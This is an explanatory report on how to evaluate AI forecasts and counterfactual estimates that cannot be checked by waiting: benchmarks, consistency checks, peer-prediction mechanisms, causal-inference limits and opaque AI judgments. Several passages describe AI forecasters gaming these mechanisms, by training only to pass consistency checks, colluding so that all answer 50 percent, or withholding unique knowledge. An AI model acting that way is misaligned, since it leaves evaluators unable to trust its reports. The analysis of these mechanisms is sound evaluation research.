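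On short-range questions, AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions whose answers nobody knows when forecasters submit, so no model can have read them. At that time, expert humans clearly beat the best language model. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people whom earlier tournaments identified as exceptionally accurate. The top system came from Cassi AI, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. A system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts, so the newest entries have been ranked only on their forecasts of events a few weeks away.

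Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. The human forecasts come from a single round in 2024, and the benchmark's organisers use statistics to estimate how the same people would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this racing against a frozen baseline. The institute agrees that the estimate gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

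Another objection is that half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where the going price is itself a forecast, and ForecastBench gives the forecasters that price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, 442 did worse on these questions than the price they had been given. None, including the superforecasters, demonstrably did better. A program that repeated the price would have outranked most of the field. Most questions about 2060 have no busy market whose price a system could copy.

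Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid the frozen baseline by having professional forecasters and AI "bots" answer the same new questions. A team of ten professionals is compared with a team of the ten best bots, based on how much probability each team gave the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that means they gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. The gap shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and to 0.26 in the summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance.

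Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking. Even a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in late August in a separate Metaculus contest open to everyone. De Neufville, who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans.

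These forecasting tournaments cover short horizons. The spring questions in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) all resolved between January and May 2026. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) treats AI as having already succeeded on ordinary questions and asks how far that success will extend to unusual ones. No AI system has a scored record on forecasts made ten or more years ahead.

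### What short-range skill implies about the long range

Humans have a small record of 25-year forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked a total of 47 forecasters for probabilities that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them all. The table gives the Brier scores, along with those of two mechanical rules: always predicting no change, and always giving the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

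| Questions and forecasters | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status: "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear status: actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
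| Borders: "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Borders: actual frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

All the forecasters were less accurate at longer horizons, but their forecasts still had some value. The nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72 percent to the changes that happened within 25 years and 9 percent to those that did not. The other forecasters gave 52 and 13 percent. On borders, specialist knowledge made no difference at any horizon, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear questions. By 25 years, the border forecasters were only slightly more accurate than the rule based on actual frequencies.

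The results show that some people can forecast 25 years ahead, and they give some support to the idea that people who are better in the short run stay better. Performance also depended heavily on the subject. On borders, the forecasters' lead over the actual-frequency rule fell from 0.03 at five years to 0.02 at 25, while the nuclear specialists' lead rose from zero to 0.05. At five years, only one country on the nuclear list had changed status, so the specialists scored no better than someone who said "no change" every time.

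The evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues stress. They picked variables that change slowly, to give forecasters a chance. India, Pakistan and North Korea account for all the nuclear changes. The 15 nuclear specialists spent about a minute on each country. The answer scale had steps of ten percentage points, so 65 percent of all the answers were zero.

Forecasters' scores also depend on the single outcome that happened. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent on average, against 13 percent for the others, and they scored better because there was no war. Had there been one, their average Brier score would have been worse than the others', at 0.85 against 0.73. Nobody can tell from the outcome whose probability was closer to the truth. Even if the real risk had been 5 percent a year, the world would have had about a 28 percent chance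 of avoiding nuclear war for 25 years.

The step from short-range to long-range forecasting is probably larger for AI systems than it was for those specialists. Some of the skills that help them predict the next quarter won't help with 2060, such as reading the latest news quickly, looking up how often similar things have happened, and working out what a data series usually does in a month. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that language models have an advantage over people on such data questions. The nuclear specialists had a rough understanding of which states had a weapons programme, a reason to want a bomb and nobody able to stop them, and this kind of understanding stays useful for longer. Winning a tournament about car deliveries is weak evidence that an AI system has such understanding, though it might well have it, perhaps more than any person does.

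Recent forecasts about AI are a reason for caution about relying on general forecasting skill. Superforecasters have the best record on geopolitical events, but Todd (2026) estimates in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they and the general public underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Alexander adds that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year. Claude's Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came out that November.

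A single surprise of this kind proves little, since about one in twenty events given a 5 percent chance should happen. A run of misses in the same direction is more worrying. Those forecasters had excellent records, but mainly in fields where next year usually resembles this one. Most forecasts about 2060 depend partly on how fast AI develops, so an error about that would affect many of them.

### Finding errors without waiting

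People can show that some forecasts are wrong before the outcome is known. Suppose an AI system gives a 30 percent chance that people will land on Mars by 2035 and, asked separately, a 25 percent chance that they will land by 2040. Every landing by 2035 is also a landing by 2040, so the second probability has to be at least as large as the first. At least one of the two must therefore be wrong.

The mistake would lose the system money if it traded at its own probabilities, in contracts that pay a dollar if the event happens. A trader could sell it the 2035 contract for 30 cents and buy the 2040 contract from it for 25 cents, keeping five cents. If people land by 2035, the trader receives a dollar on one contract and pays a dollar on the other. If they land after 2035 but by 2040, the trader receives a dollar and pays nothing. If they land later or never, neither contract pays. The trader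 makes at least five cents in every case, so the system's two probabilities can't both be right.

In "Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed testing whether a system's answers are consistent with one another when nobody can mark them as right or wrong. One of their examples was Leela, a chess engine far stronger than any human. Nobody knows the correct winning probability in a difficult position, but it should be the same in the mirror image, and Leela's two estimates sometimes differed. They also tested GPT-4, a leading language model at the time. For quantities that can only rise, it sometimes forecast a lower value for one year than for the year before. When they asked for the probabilities of two related events, and of each event given the other, the four answers strongly violated the laws of probability more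 than half the time.

"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" (Paleka et al., 2024) later turned the trader's guaranteed profit into a general measure of inconsistency and compared it with Brier scores on resolved questions. Models that were more consistent also tended to be more accurate. Human forecasters showed a similar pattern. Tetlock and colleagues compared each person's answers with a formula for risk that builds up over time. At a steady 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. Most people who gave a five-year risk of 10 percent or more raised it too little for the longer periods. The nuclear specialists, who were the more accurate group, came closest to the formula.

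Unlike the two Mars forecasts, forecasts that depart from that formula can be consistent, because the yearly risk may change. A check can be strict only when it tests for something logically necessary. A later deadline can't lower the probability of an event, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 percent, and the probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one.

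The strict checks establish little about how accurate a forecast is. In the Mars example, they prove that at least one of the two probabilities is off by at least 2.5 percentage points, but not which one. The real probabilities might be 27 percent for both dates, 2 percent for both, or 80 and 90 percent. If the system changed its answers to 25 and 30 percent, it would pass but could still be as wrong as before.

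A forecaster can pass every consistency check and know nothing about the future. The rule "no change, ever" gives each country a zero chance of going nuclear by any date and a 100 percent chance of not doing so, and those answers never contradict each other. On the 25-year nuclear questions, the rule scored 0.12 and the specialists scored 0.05. Any coherent picture of the future passes, including one in which AI progress stopped in 2026 and one in which AI solved everything by 2030. Consistency checks reveal careless or muddled thinking, but they can't reveal a mistaken assumption that the forecaster applies everywhere.

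These checks also become less useful as systems improve. De Neufville notes that getting AI forecasters to give probabilities that add to 100 percent was still a real problem in 2023 but no longer is. The remaining contradictions are rarer, so testers have to search for them. In the chess experiments, a program that generated new positions from earlier ones found strong inconsistencies 40 times as often as random sampling did, though still in only 0.4 percent of positions. If a developer trained a system to pass the checks, a pass would be even weaker evidence, because the system could learn to make its answers consistent without learning anything about the world.

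### Paying forecasters before the outcome is known

Another approach scores a forecast against other people's forecasts instead of the missing outcome. Evaluators can use it for questions that resolve too late and for those that never resolve, such as conditional forecasts whose condition never occurs.

Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Tetlock proposed the simplest version, reciprocal scoring, in 2021. Two groups of skilled forecasters work separately on the same question, and each forecaster earns more the closer they come to the other group's typical answer. If a forecaster thinks the other group is competent, hard-working and honest, and has seen much the same evidence, their best guess at its answer is their own honest estimate, so trying to find the truth is the best way to earn the reward.

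*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run danger from AI. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much. Scoring a forecast about 2100 against the specialists' forecasts would therefore reward a pessimistic answer, while scoring it against the superforecasters' would reward a more optimistic one. This scoring method can't show which group is right.

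Self-resolving markets are designed to make the reference answer better than the forecasts scored against it. In the version that Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen published in 2023, forecasters take turns stating a probability, and each sees the earlier ones. After every turn, the market may end at random. The organiser then pays all but the last few forecasters according to how closely their probabilities match the final one. The last forecaster has seen every other report and has some information of their own, so the final probability should be the best available substitute for the outcome. This works only if the forecasters start from the same background beliefs, update them correctly, each hold some separate evidence, and expect the others to be honest.

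Peer prediction uses forecasts about other forecasters. Qiu, Carroll and Allen presented a version for language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They illustrate the idea with the puzzle of how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The answer is four, because travelling around the big circle adds a turn, but most people say three, the ratio of the radii. The people who set the puzzle for an American college entrance exam in 1982 also got it wrong.

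Suppose Alice answers four and Bob answers three, and a judge who can't do the geometry asks each to guess the other's answer. Alice knows the tempting mistake, so she guesses that Bob said three. Bob sees nothing wrong with his own answer, so he guesses that Alice also said three. Someone who knows more can simulate someone who knows less, but the reverse is much harder, so when only Alice guesses correctly, the judge concludes that she is the better expert.

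Qiu and colleagues say this simple test assumes that Alice and Bob are honest, start from the same beliefs and reason perfectly from what they know. A contestant can easily cheat by giving a random answer, say eleven. If the contestant also correctly guesses that Bob said three, they will look like an expert, because Bob can't predict the eleven.

The improved mechanism adds a third participant, Carol, who reads Alice's answer and then assigns a probability to what Bob has said. Alice's reward increases with how much her answer helps Carol predict Bob's, and Carol's increases with the accuracy of her predictions. Everyone plays each role in turn. Alice no longer gains from answering at random, because a random answer doesn't help Carol predict Bob's. But if Alice knows something that nobody else knows, revealing it doesn't help Carol either, so Alice has no reason to mention it. This is a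 serious gap for forecasts beyond human expertise, because the most valuable thing a system could report might be something no one else has noticed.

All these methods reward agreement in some form, so participants can defeat them by coordinating. Two groups of AI forecasters that agreed to answer 50 percent to every question would match perfectly without doing any work. Qiu and colleagues propose making the group large and diverse, so that a conspiracy is hard to organise and no participant can be sure that it alone knows something. In their presentation they call these remedies "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

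Forecasters who learned from the same data can make the same error without colluding. Suppose that two copies of a model both put the chance of some event at 5 percent, and the real chance is 40 percent. Under reciprocal scoring with squared differences, each copy gets a perfect score of zero because it matches the other. A third forecaster who honestly reports 40 percent gets a penalty of 0.12 for disagreeing with them. If questions like this one resolved, the third forecaster would have the better average Brier score, 0.24 compared with about 0.36 for the copies.

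Models from different companies judge each other better than copies of a single model do, but they were trained on much of the same text, and those in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues made similar research mistakes. Qiu and colleagues would also add people, which makes the group more varied. A test on questions that resolve within weeks could show how often the members are wrong on the same questions. It would not reveal an assumption about the coming decades that all the members, including the people, picked up from the same books.

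## Estimates of what would have happened otherwise

Unlike a forecast about 2060, a counterfactual claim can never be checked by waiting to see what happens. Examples are "this patient would have died without the operation" and "the recession would have been worse without the tax cut". People need such claims to judge whether an action worked, because its effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

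### The missing outcome

Statisticians give each person two potential outcomes, *Y*(1) with a treatment and *Y*(0) without it, and define the effect on that person as *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* uses the example of Joyce, who would live four more years with the standard treatment but only one with a new kind of surgery. If Joyce gets the standard treatment, her doctors see her live four more years but never learn how long she would have lived after the surgery. One of the two outcomes is always missing, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the fundamental problem of causal inference. The same problem applies to estimates about countries.

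Average effects are easier to check. If a coin toss decides which of 2,000 patients get a drug, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. The untreated group's recovery rate shows roughly how the treated group would have done without the drug. The difference between the two groups' recovery rates estimates the average effect, and another team can check it by running a second trial.

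### What a perfect trial leaves open

Suppose that 70 percent of patients recover with a drug and 50 percent without it, in a trial so large that chance plays no part. Then at least 20 percent of patients recover only because of the drug. The figure would be higher if the drug also stops some people from recovering. The table shows two possible populations.

| Type of patient | Drug harms nobody | Drug harms as many as possible |
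|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50% | 20% |
| Recovers only with the drug | 20% | 50% |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0% | 30% |
| Never recovers | 30% | 0% |
| **Total who recover with the drug** | 70% | 70% |
| **Total who recover without it** | 50% | 50% |

Both populations would produce the same trial results. The share of patients the drug helps must be 20 points higher than the share it harms. It can harm at most 30 percent, because only 30 percent fail to recover when they take it, so the share it helps is between 20 and 50 percent. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) derives the general formula from the laws of probability, and that formula gives the same range. The trial's results cannot narrow the range any further.

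A larger trial of the same kind would only measure the two recovery rates, 70 percent with the drug and 50 percent without it, more precisely. As *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains, randomisation provides no information about how a person's outcome with the drug relates to the same person's outcome without it. For a patient who took the drug and recovered, the chance that the drug made the difference is between 20/70 and 50/70, or 29 to 71 percent. If one AI system estimated this chance at 35 percent and another at 65 percent, the trial could not show which was right.

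Further assumptions would narrow the range. If the drug never prevents a recovery, it helps exactly 20 percent of patients. A trial can refute that assumption by finding a group of patients who do worse on the drug, but it cannot confirm it, because a group that does better on average may still include people whom the drug harms. If recovering with the drug and recovering without it are statistically independent, the drug helps 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent. No trial of this kind can test that assumption, because nobody ever sees both outcomes in the same patient.

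More information about the patients can also narrow the estimate, without an untestable assumption. Suppose half of them carry a certain gene. Among carriers, everyone recovers with the drug and 40 percent recover without it. Among the others, 40 percent recover with it and 60 percent without. The overall recovery rates are still 70 percent with the drug and 50 percent without. But the drug can't have stopped any carrier from recovering, so it helps exactly 60 percent of carriers. It helps between 0 and 40 percent of the others, so it helps 30 to 50 percent of all patients. It also harms at least 10 percent of all patients, so the assumption that it harms nobody was false. Researchers can check these recovery rates in any trial that records the gene.

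Doctors can estimate a drug's effect on one patient with a chronic condition such as migraine by alternating the drug with a placebo, if they assume that the patient stays much the same from month to month. Nobody can run such a test on a patient who has died or a recession that is over.

### Testing estimates against experiments

Often nobody has run a trial, so analysts have to estimate a treatment's effect from records of who happened to get it. In 1986, Robert LaLonde tested this approach using an American job-training programme that had assigned its places at random, so the true average effect was known. He replaced the programme's control group with people from national surveys and applied the standard methods of the time. The resulting estimates varied widely and were often large and negative, according to *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024).

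In the subset of the data that most researchers now use, the experiment showed that training raised men's yearly earnings by $1,794. Comparing the trainees directly with the two survey samples suggests that training lowered earnings by about $8,500 or $15,200, depending on the sample, because the people in the surveys had much better jobs to begin with. Newer methods compare trainees only with people of similar age, education and work history. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba used these methods to get close to the experimental result.

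That success was partly luck. All these methods assume that, among people who look alike in the data, who received the training was as good as random. Nobody can test this directly, but a placebo test can cast doubt on it. Training began after 1975, so it cannot have changed earnings that year. Yet when Imbens and Xu applied the modern methods to 1975 earnings, all of them found a large negative "effect". The methods also did badly on subgroups. In the sample where they got the average about right, their estimates for different kinds of trainee ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, while the experiment's ranged from −$236 to $3,817. On LaLonde's original group of men, they got the average wrong as well. Without the experiment, an analyst could not have known which of these results to trust.

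Large amounts of data do not necessarily help. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) reports a similar test on advertising at Facebook, using 663 experiments and over 5,000 facts about each user. For the outcomes closest to a purchase, the ads typically produced a 6 percent increase, and the estimates were typically off by 62 percentage points. Facebook's systems had chosen who saw each ad partly using information missing from the data. Data on the right things may help more. One project uses US tax and census records to build comparison groups for job training. Social Finance, a partner in the project, describes the estimates as being as reliable as those from trials, though it has an interest in the project's success.

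*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) also applied LaLonde's test to an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the model wrote its own analysis code, its errors were often larger than the effect it was trying to measure. It did better within a fixed procedure that checks whether the groups are comparable, with a median error of 19 percent using one survey and 52 percent using the other.

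The $1,794 figure appears in so many papers that the model could have repeated it from memory. To test this, Chou and colleagues resampled the data, renamed the columns and shifted the trainees' earnings by known amounts. The model's estimates moved by about 80 cents for every dollar of the shift and were almost never close to $1,794, so it was not repeating the published figure.

The 19 percent figure still deserves less weight because it comes from the sample that Imbens and Xu consider unusually easy. The result on the harder sample is more encouraging in one way. A second AI role, which reviews the analysis, refused to certify the estimate in 19 of 20 runs because the trainees and the survey sample had too little in common.

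These tests also favour questions that suit the methods. *Design differences explain variation in results* describes a project that tried to reproduce 32 medical trials from insurance records. The researchers chose trials whose main outcomes and treatments appear in such records. People most need these methods when no trial is possible, but without a trial nobody can measure how much worse the methods perform.

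### Predicting experiments before the results are out

A language model can also estimate an effect before an experiment's results are public, and the estimate can then be checked against those results. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the answers of Americans in 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 actual effects, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation remained high for studies that were not yet public when the model's training data ended, so results in the training data are unlikely to explain it.

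A model's estimates can correlate highly with the real effects and still be the wrong size. If it doubled every effect, the correlation would still be 1. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, notes that in the version published in *Nature* in 2026, GPT-4's estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Combining its estimates with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

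Newer models are better at estimating the size of effects. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models researchers' registered study plans and asked them 1,459 questions about 36 papers first released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data ran to the end of April, answered the 862 questions from papers released since May, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of income in a region were $10,000, that would be an error of $530.

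Most effects in these papers are small, so comparing the models with a simple guess is more informative than looking at their errors alone. Guessing the average effect in the other papers gives a median error of 0.082, and Astra's average squared error was 39 percent lower than with this guess. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80 percent of the time, and for five of the six models they did so 75 to 83 percent of the time.

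To guard against leaks, Vivalt gave the models no internet access and excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in a talk, an abstract or a news report. Vivalt also asked the models whether they remembered a result, and they answered yes for some of the excluded papers and for none of the others. Each model still beat the simple guess when up to half of the papers were dropped, starting with the ones it had predicted best. The selection of questions is a bigger concern, because only about one in ten of the 14,103 questions drafted could be matched closely enough with a usable result, and well-documented studies may be the easiest to predict.

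These are nearly all predictions of averages. AI seems to perform worse as the claims get closer to individuals. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, where an effect depends on some other factor. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports that "digital twins", AI models of particular people, do not yet reproduce those people's views.

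Where no experiment exists, developers often check a simulation by comparing its simulated people's answers with those of real people. This is a poor substitute because closer answers don't guarantee a better estimate of an effect. Suppose a message raises people's answers by 2 points on a 100-point scale. A simulation that comes within 10 points of every person's answer can still predict that the message lowers them. One that misses every answer by 15 points can still estimate the effect correctly if its errors are the same with and without the message.

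Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether models that give realistic answers also estimate effects accurately, using climate messages and 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Across countries, the correlation between errors in predicting people's answers and errors in estimating effects was 0.10. Choosing the prompt that produced the most realistic answers made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine cases. The models were small and older. Current ones may make smaller errors, but realistic answers would not be evidence that they do. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on data from 210 past experiments, and its answers in new studies matched the human ones 26 percent better. That improvement alone does not show that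 its estimates of effects improved.

### Forecasts whose condition never occurs

Many forecasts have a condition, such as "if the central bank raises interest rates in March, unemployment will pass 6 percent by December". If the bank doesn't raise rates in March, there is no outcome to score the forecast against. Paying forecasters for matching one another avoids the need for an outcome, but it can reward a shared mistake.

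Estimates of what would have happened otherwise are especially hard to check when people follow the advice based on them. If an AI system warns that a company will fail unless it adopts a certain plan, and the company adopts the plan, nobody finds out whether it would have failed without it. The system could be wrong about every alternative it argued against, and none of those errors would appear in its record.

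Even when the condition occurs, a good forecast may not describe the condition's effect. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) distinguishes P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of *Y* in cases where *X* happens, from P(*Y* | do(*X*)), the probability of *Y* if someone makes *X* happen. *Y* can be more likely in cases where *X* happens even though making *X* happen would make *Y* less likely.

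Suppose the economy is strong half the time and weak half the time. If the central bank leaves interest rates alone, unemployment has a 10 percent chance of passing 6 percent in a strong economy and a 50 percent chance in a weak one. Raising rates adds 10 percentage points to either chance. The bank raises rates 90 percent of the time when the economy is strong and 10 percent of the time when it is weak. Unemployment therefore passes 6 percent after 24 percent of rate rises (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60) and after 46 percent of decisions to leave rates alone (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 50). A forecaster who gives these probabilities is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who reads them as advice will conclude that raising rates reduces the risk of high unemployment, when it increases that risk by 10 points in both strong and weak economies.

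An organisation that makes the same decision many times can solve both problems by deciding a few cases by lottery. A training agency could give out one place in twenty at random and score the forecasts for everyone in the draw, whether or not they got a place. A central bank is unlikely to use this method to set interest rates.

### Claims about a single history

The claim "Without this policy, the recession would have been worse" is about one country at one time. Supporters can make it however the recession turns out, by saying that a mild recession shows the policy worked or that a deep one would have been deeper without it. Tetlock (2015) taught a class on this difficulty, "The Elusive Control Groups in Policy Debates", in *Edge Master Class 2015*.

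Similar countries are only a rough control group. Suppose output falls by 3 percent in a country that cut taxes, and by 2, 4, 6 and 8 percent in four similar countries that did not. The average fall in the four is 5 percent, so the tax cut seems to have saved 2 points of output. But the same method can be applied to the country where output fell by 2 percent. Output in the other three countries without a tax cut fell by an average of 6 percent, so this country appears to have gained 4 points from a tax cut that never happened. An apparent gain of 2 points is therefore well within the ordinary differences between countries. The government may also have been able to afford a tax cut because its finances were sound, and sound finances would have softened the recession anyway.

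More cases would help, but there are few comparable recessions, so researchers have turned to simulations. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme on questions such as "how would history have been different if actor X had instead done Y?" Nobody can rerun real history, so the programme tested methods by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations.

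Lee and colleagues do the same for language models with Freeciv, a strategy game about rival civilisations. They copy a saved game, turn one civilisation into a republic or give it 500 gold, and play the altered copy forward. Forecasts can then be scored against the outcomes of both the original and the altered game. All nine models compared made better forecasts on average when told about the change, with Brier scores improving by between 0.01 and 0.06. This is good evidence that the models can reason about interventions in Freeciv. But the game has fixed rules and scripted computer opponents, so the skill may not carry over to a country whose citizens and companies adapt.

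A claim about what would have happened can be less definite than it sounds. Continuing the same saved game with different random numbers can lead to different endings. If economies are like that, "the recession would have been worse" may only mean that it would have been worse in most of the ways events could have gone.

### What greater ability could add

An AI's estimate may rest on an argument that is harder to follow than an economist's, but a human economist who makes the claim about the recession faces the same obstacle as the most capable AI system, because neither has seen the other history. The Riemann proof was too long for people to read, but a machine could go through it. The recession claim depends on an outcome that never occurred, so there is no record of it for a person or a machine to check.

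A more capable system could still do better than people, for example by finding something like the gene in the drug example, which narrows the range of possible answers and which a trial can then confirm. In the best case, it would name in advance the patients who will recover only with the drug. Doctors could then give the drug to a random half of them. If everyone in that half recovered and nobody in the other half did, the claim would be right for practically all of them, although nobody had seen both outcomes for any one patient. For much the same reason, people are sure that a lamp would have stayed dark if nobody had pressed the switch.

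AI predictions can also make experiments cheaper by reducing the number of participants they need. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) proposes having a language model predict each participant's outcomes from information collected before the trial. Analysts can then subtract these predictions from the actual outcomes in both groups. Because participants are assigned to groups at random, bad predictions add noise but do not favour either group, so analysts do not have to trust the model. If the predictions account for three quarters of the variation in outcomes between people, a trial needs only about a quarter as many participants.

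An AI could also search records for cases where chance determined who received a treatment. Imbens and Xu re-examine a study of Massachusetts lottery players that compared people who had won prizes of different sizes. The study had six years of earlier earnings data for placebo tests, and it passed them. Public records may contain many such cases that nobody has had time to look for.

For the recession, a more capable system could at most offer a better model of the economy, which people might come to trust if it predicted events that do occur. Successful predictions would be evidence for the model, but two models can match on everything anyone observes and still differ on what would have happened otherwise, as the two columns of the drug table do. A finance ministry that wants a claim it can check should ask what the system's model predicts for the next tax cut, such as how much employment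 will differ between regions chosen by lot to receive it early and those that receive it a year later.

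## Judgments without checkable reasons, and when to trust them

For some judgments, anyone can look up whether they were right, but no expert can reproduce the reasoning behind them. Chess programs have made such judgments for decades, and AI systems now make them in medicine. A run of successes makes it reasonable to rely on the next judgment of the same kind. It is less clear when that trust should extend to claims whose outcomes nobody can look up, such as how a recession would have gone without a tax cut.

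### Chess moves without explanations

When only a few pieces remain on a chessboard, computers can work out the result of every possible position under perfect play. They store these results, and the moves that achieve them, in an endgame table. A program builds the table by working backwards from checkmate. The player to move wins if at least one move leads to a position in which the opponent loses, and loses if every move leads to a position in which the opponent wins. All other positions are draws.

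The seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions, according to *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement from the free chess website Lichess. In one of these positions, Black can hold out for 517 moves by each player before White makes a winning capture. Tables for many eight-piece positions are now also public, as Lichess' *Op1* explains.

A player who looks up one of White's 517 moves learns that it works but not its purpose, because the table contains no plan, only the results of a calculation that covered every reply. The player still has an excellent reason to believe the table, since another program can check each entry against the positions one move later, much as a proof assistant's kernel can check a proof that nobody reads.

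No such table exists for a chessboard with thirty pieces. AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, chooses moves using a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers) and a search through possible continuations. People test it by having it play, and if it wins nearly all its games against strong opponents, its moves must be good on average. But any one strange move could still be a mistake that the opponent failed to punish. The tables can show whether a move is a mistake when seven pieces remain, but a program that plays those positions perfectly may still misjudge a crowded board.

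### A patient's sex from a photograph of the eye

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained a neural network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensing layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. The network learned to estimate age, blood pressure and sex, although eye specialists did not know how to recognise sex in such photographs. In two groups of patients who were not in its training data, it gave a man's photograph a higher score for "male" than a woman's about 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

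The patients' sex was on record, so Poplin and colleagues could check the predictions without knowing how the network made them. They also mapped the areas that mattered most to each prediction. For sex, this was mainly the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Such a map doesn't show which features of an area the network used.

In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tested how much of this skill people could learn (*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*). They trained another network on only a few thousand photographs. By studying images of what influenced its decisions, they found 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine held up in new photographs, and five of those held up again in a further set. For example, the blood vessels in men's eyes have more branches on average, and the area around the optic disc is darker.

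Before learning about these features, 26 ophthalmologists who tried to pick the man's eye from pairs of photographs were right 51.6 percent of the time, no better than chance. After about 15 minutes of training, they were right 65.9 percent of the time. People with no experience of such photographs did equally well before and after training.

The 97 percent figure also measures success on pairs, so the ophthalmologists closed just under a third of the gap. The network that had suggested the features did about as well as they did, scoring 66 and 73 percent on two test sets. Some of the remaining gap may come from experience that no person could realistically acquire. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original network learned from about 1.78 million photographs.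 A doctor would need 49 years to see that many at a hundred a day.

People still cannot say what the best networks detect when they identify sex from images of the fundus, the back of the eye. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) report that a formula based on 42 measurements chosen by people identifies sex correctly in 80.4 percent of adults over 40. They call the features behind the AI's better predictions elusive, and compare them to the best moves of chess programs, which experts have to work out afterwards.

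### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, preferred different moves. They then compared the network's internal activity along its preferred continuation with its activity along worse ones, and treated each pattern that distinguished the preferred continuation as a candidate concept.

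Schut and colleagues kept a candidate only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero find the right move in new positions. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because patterns in human games could account for them as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games.

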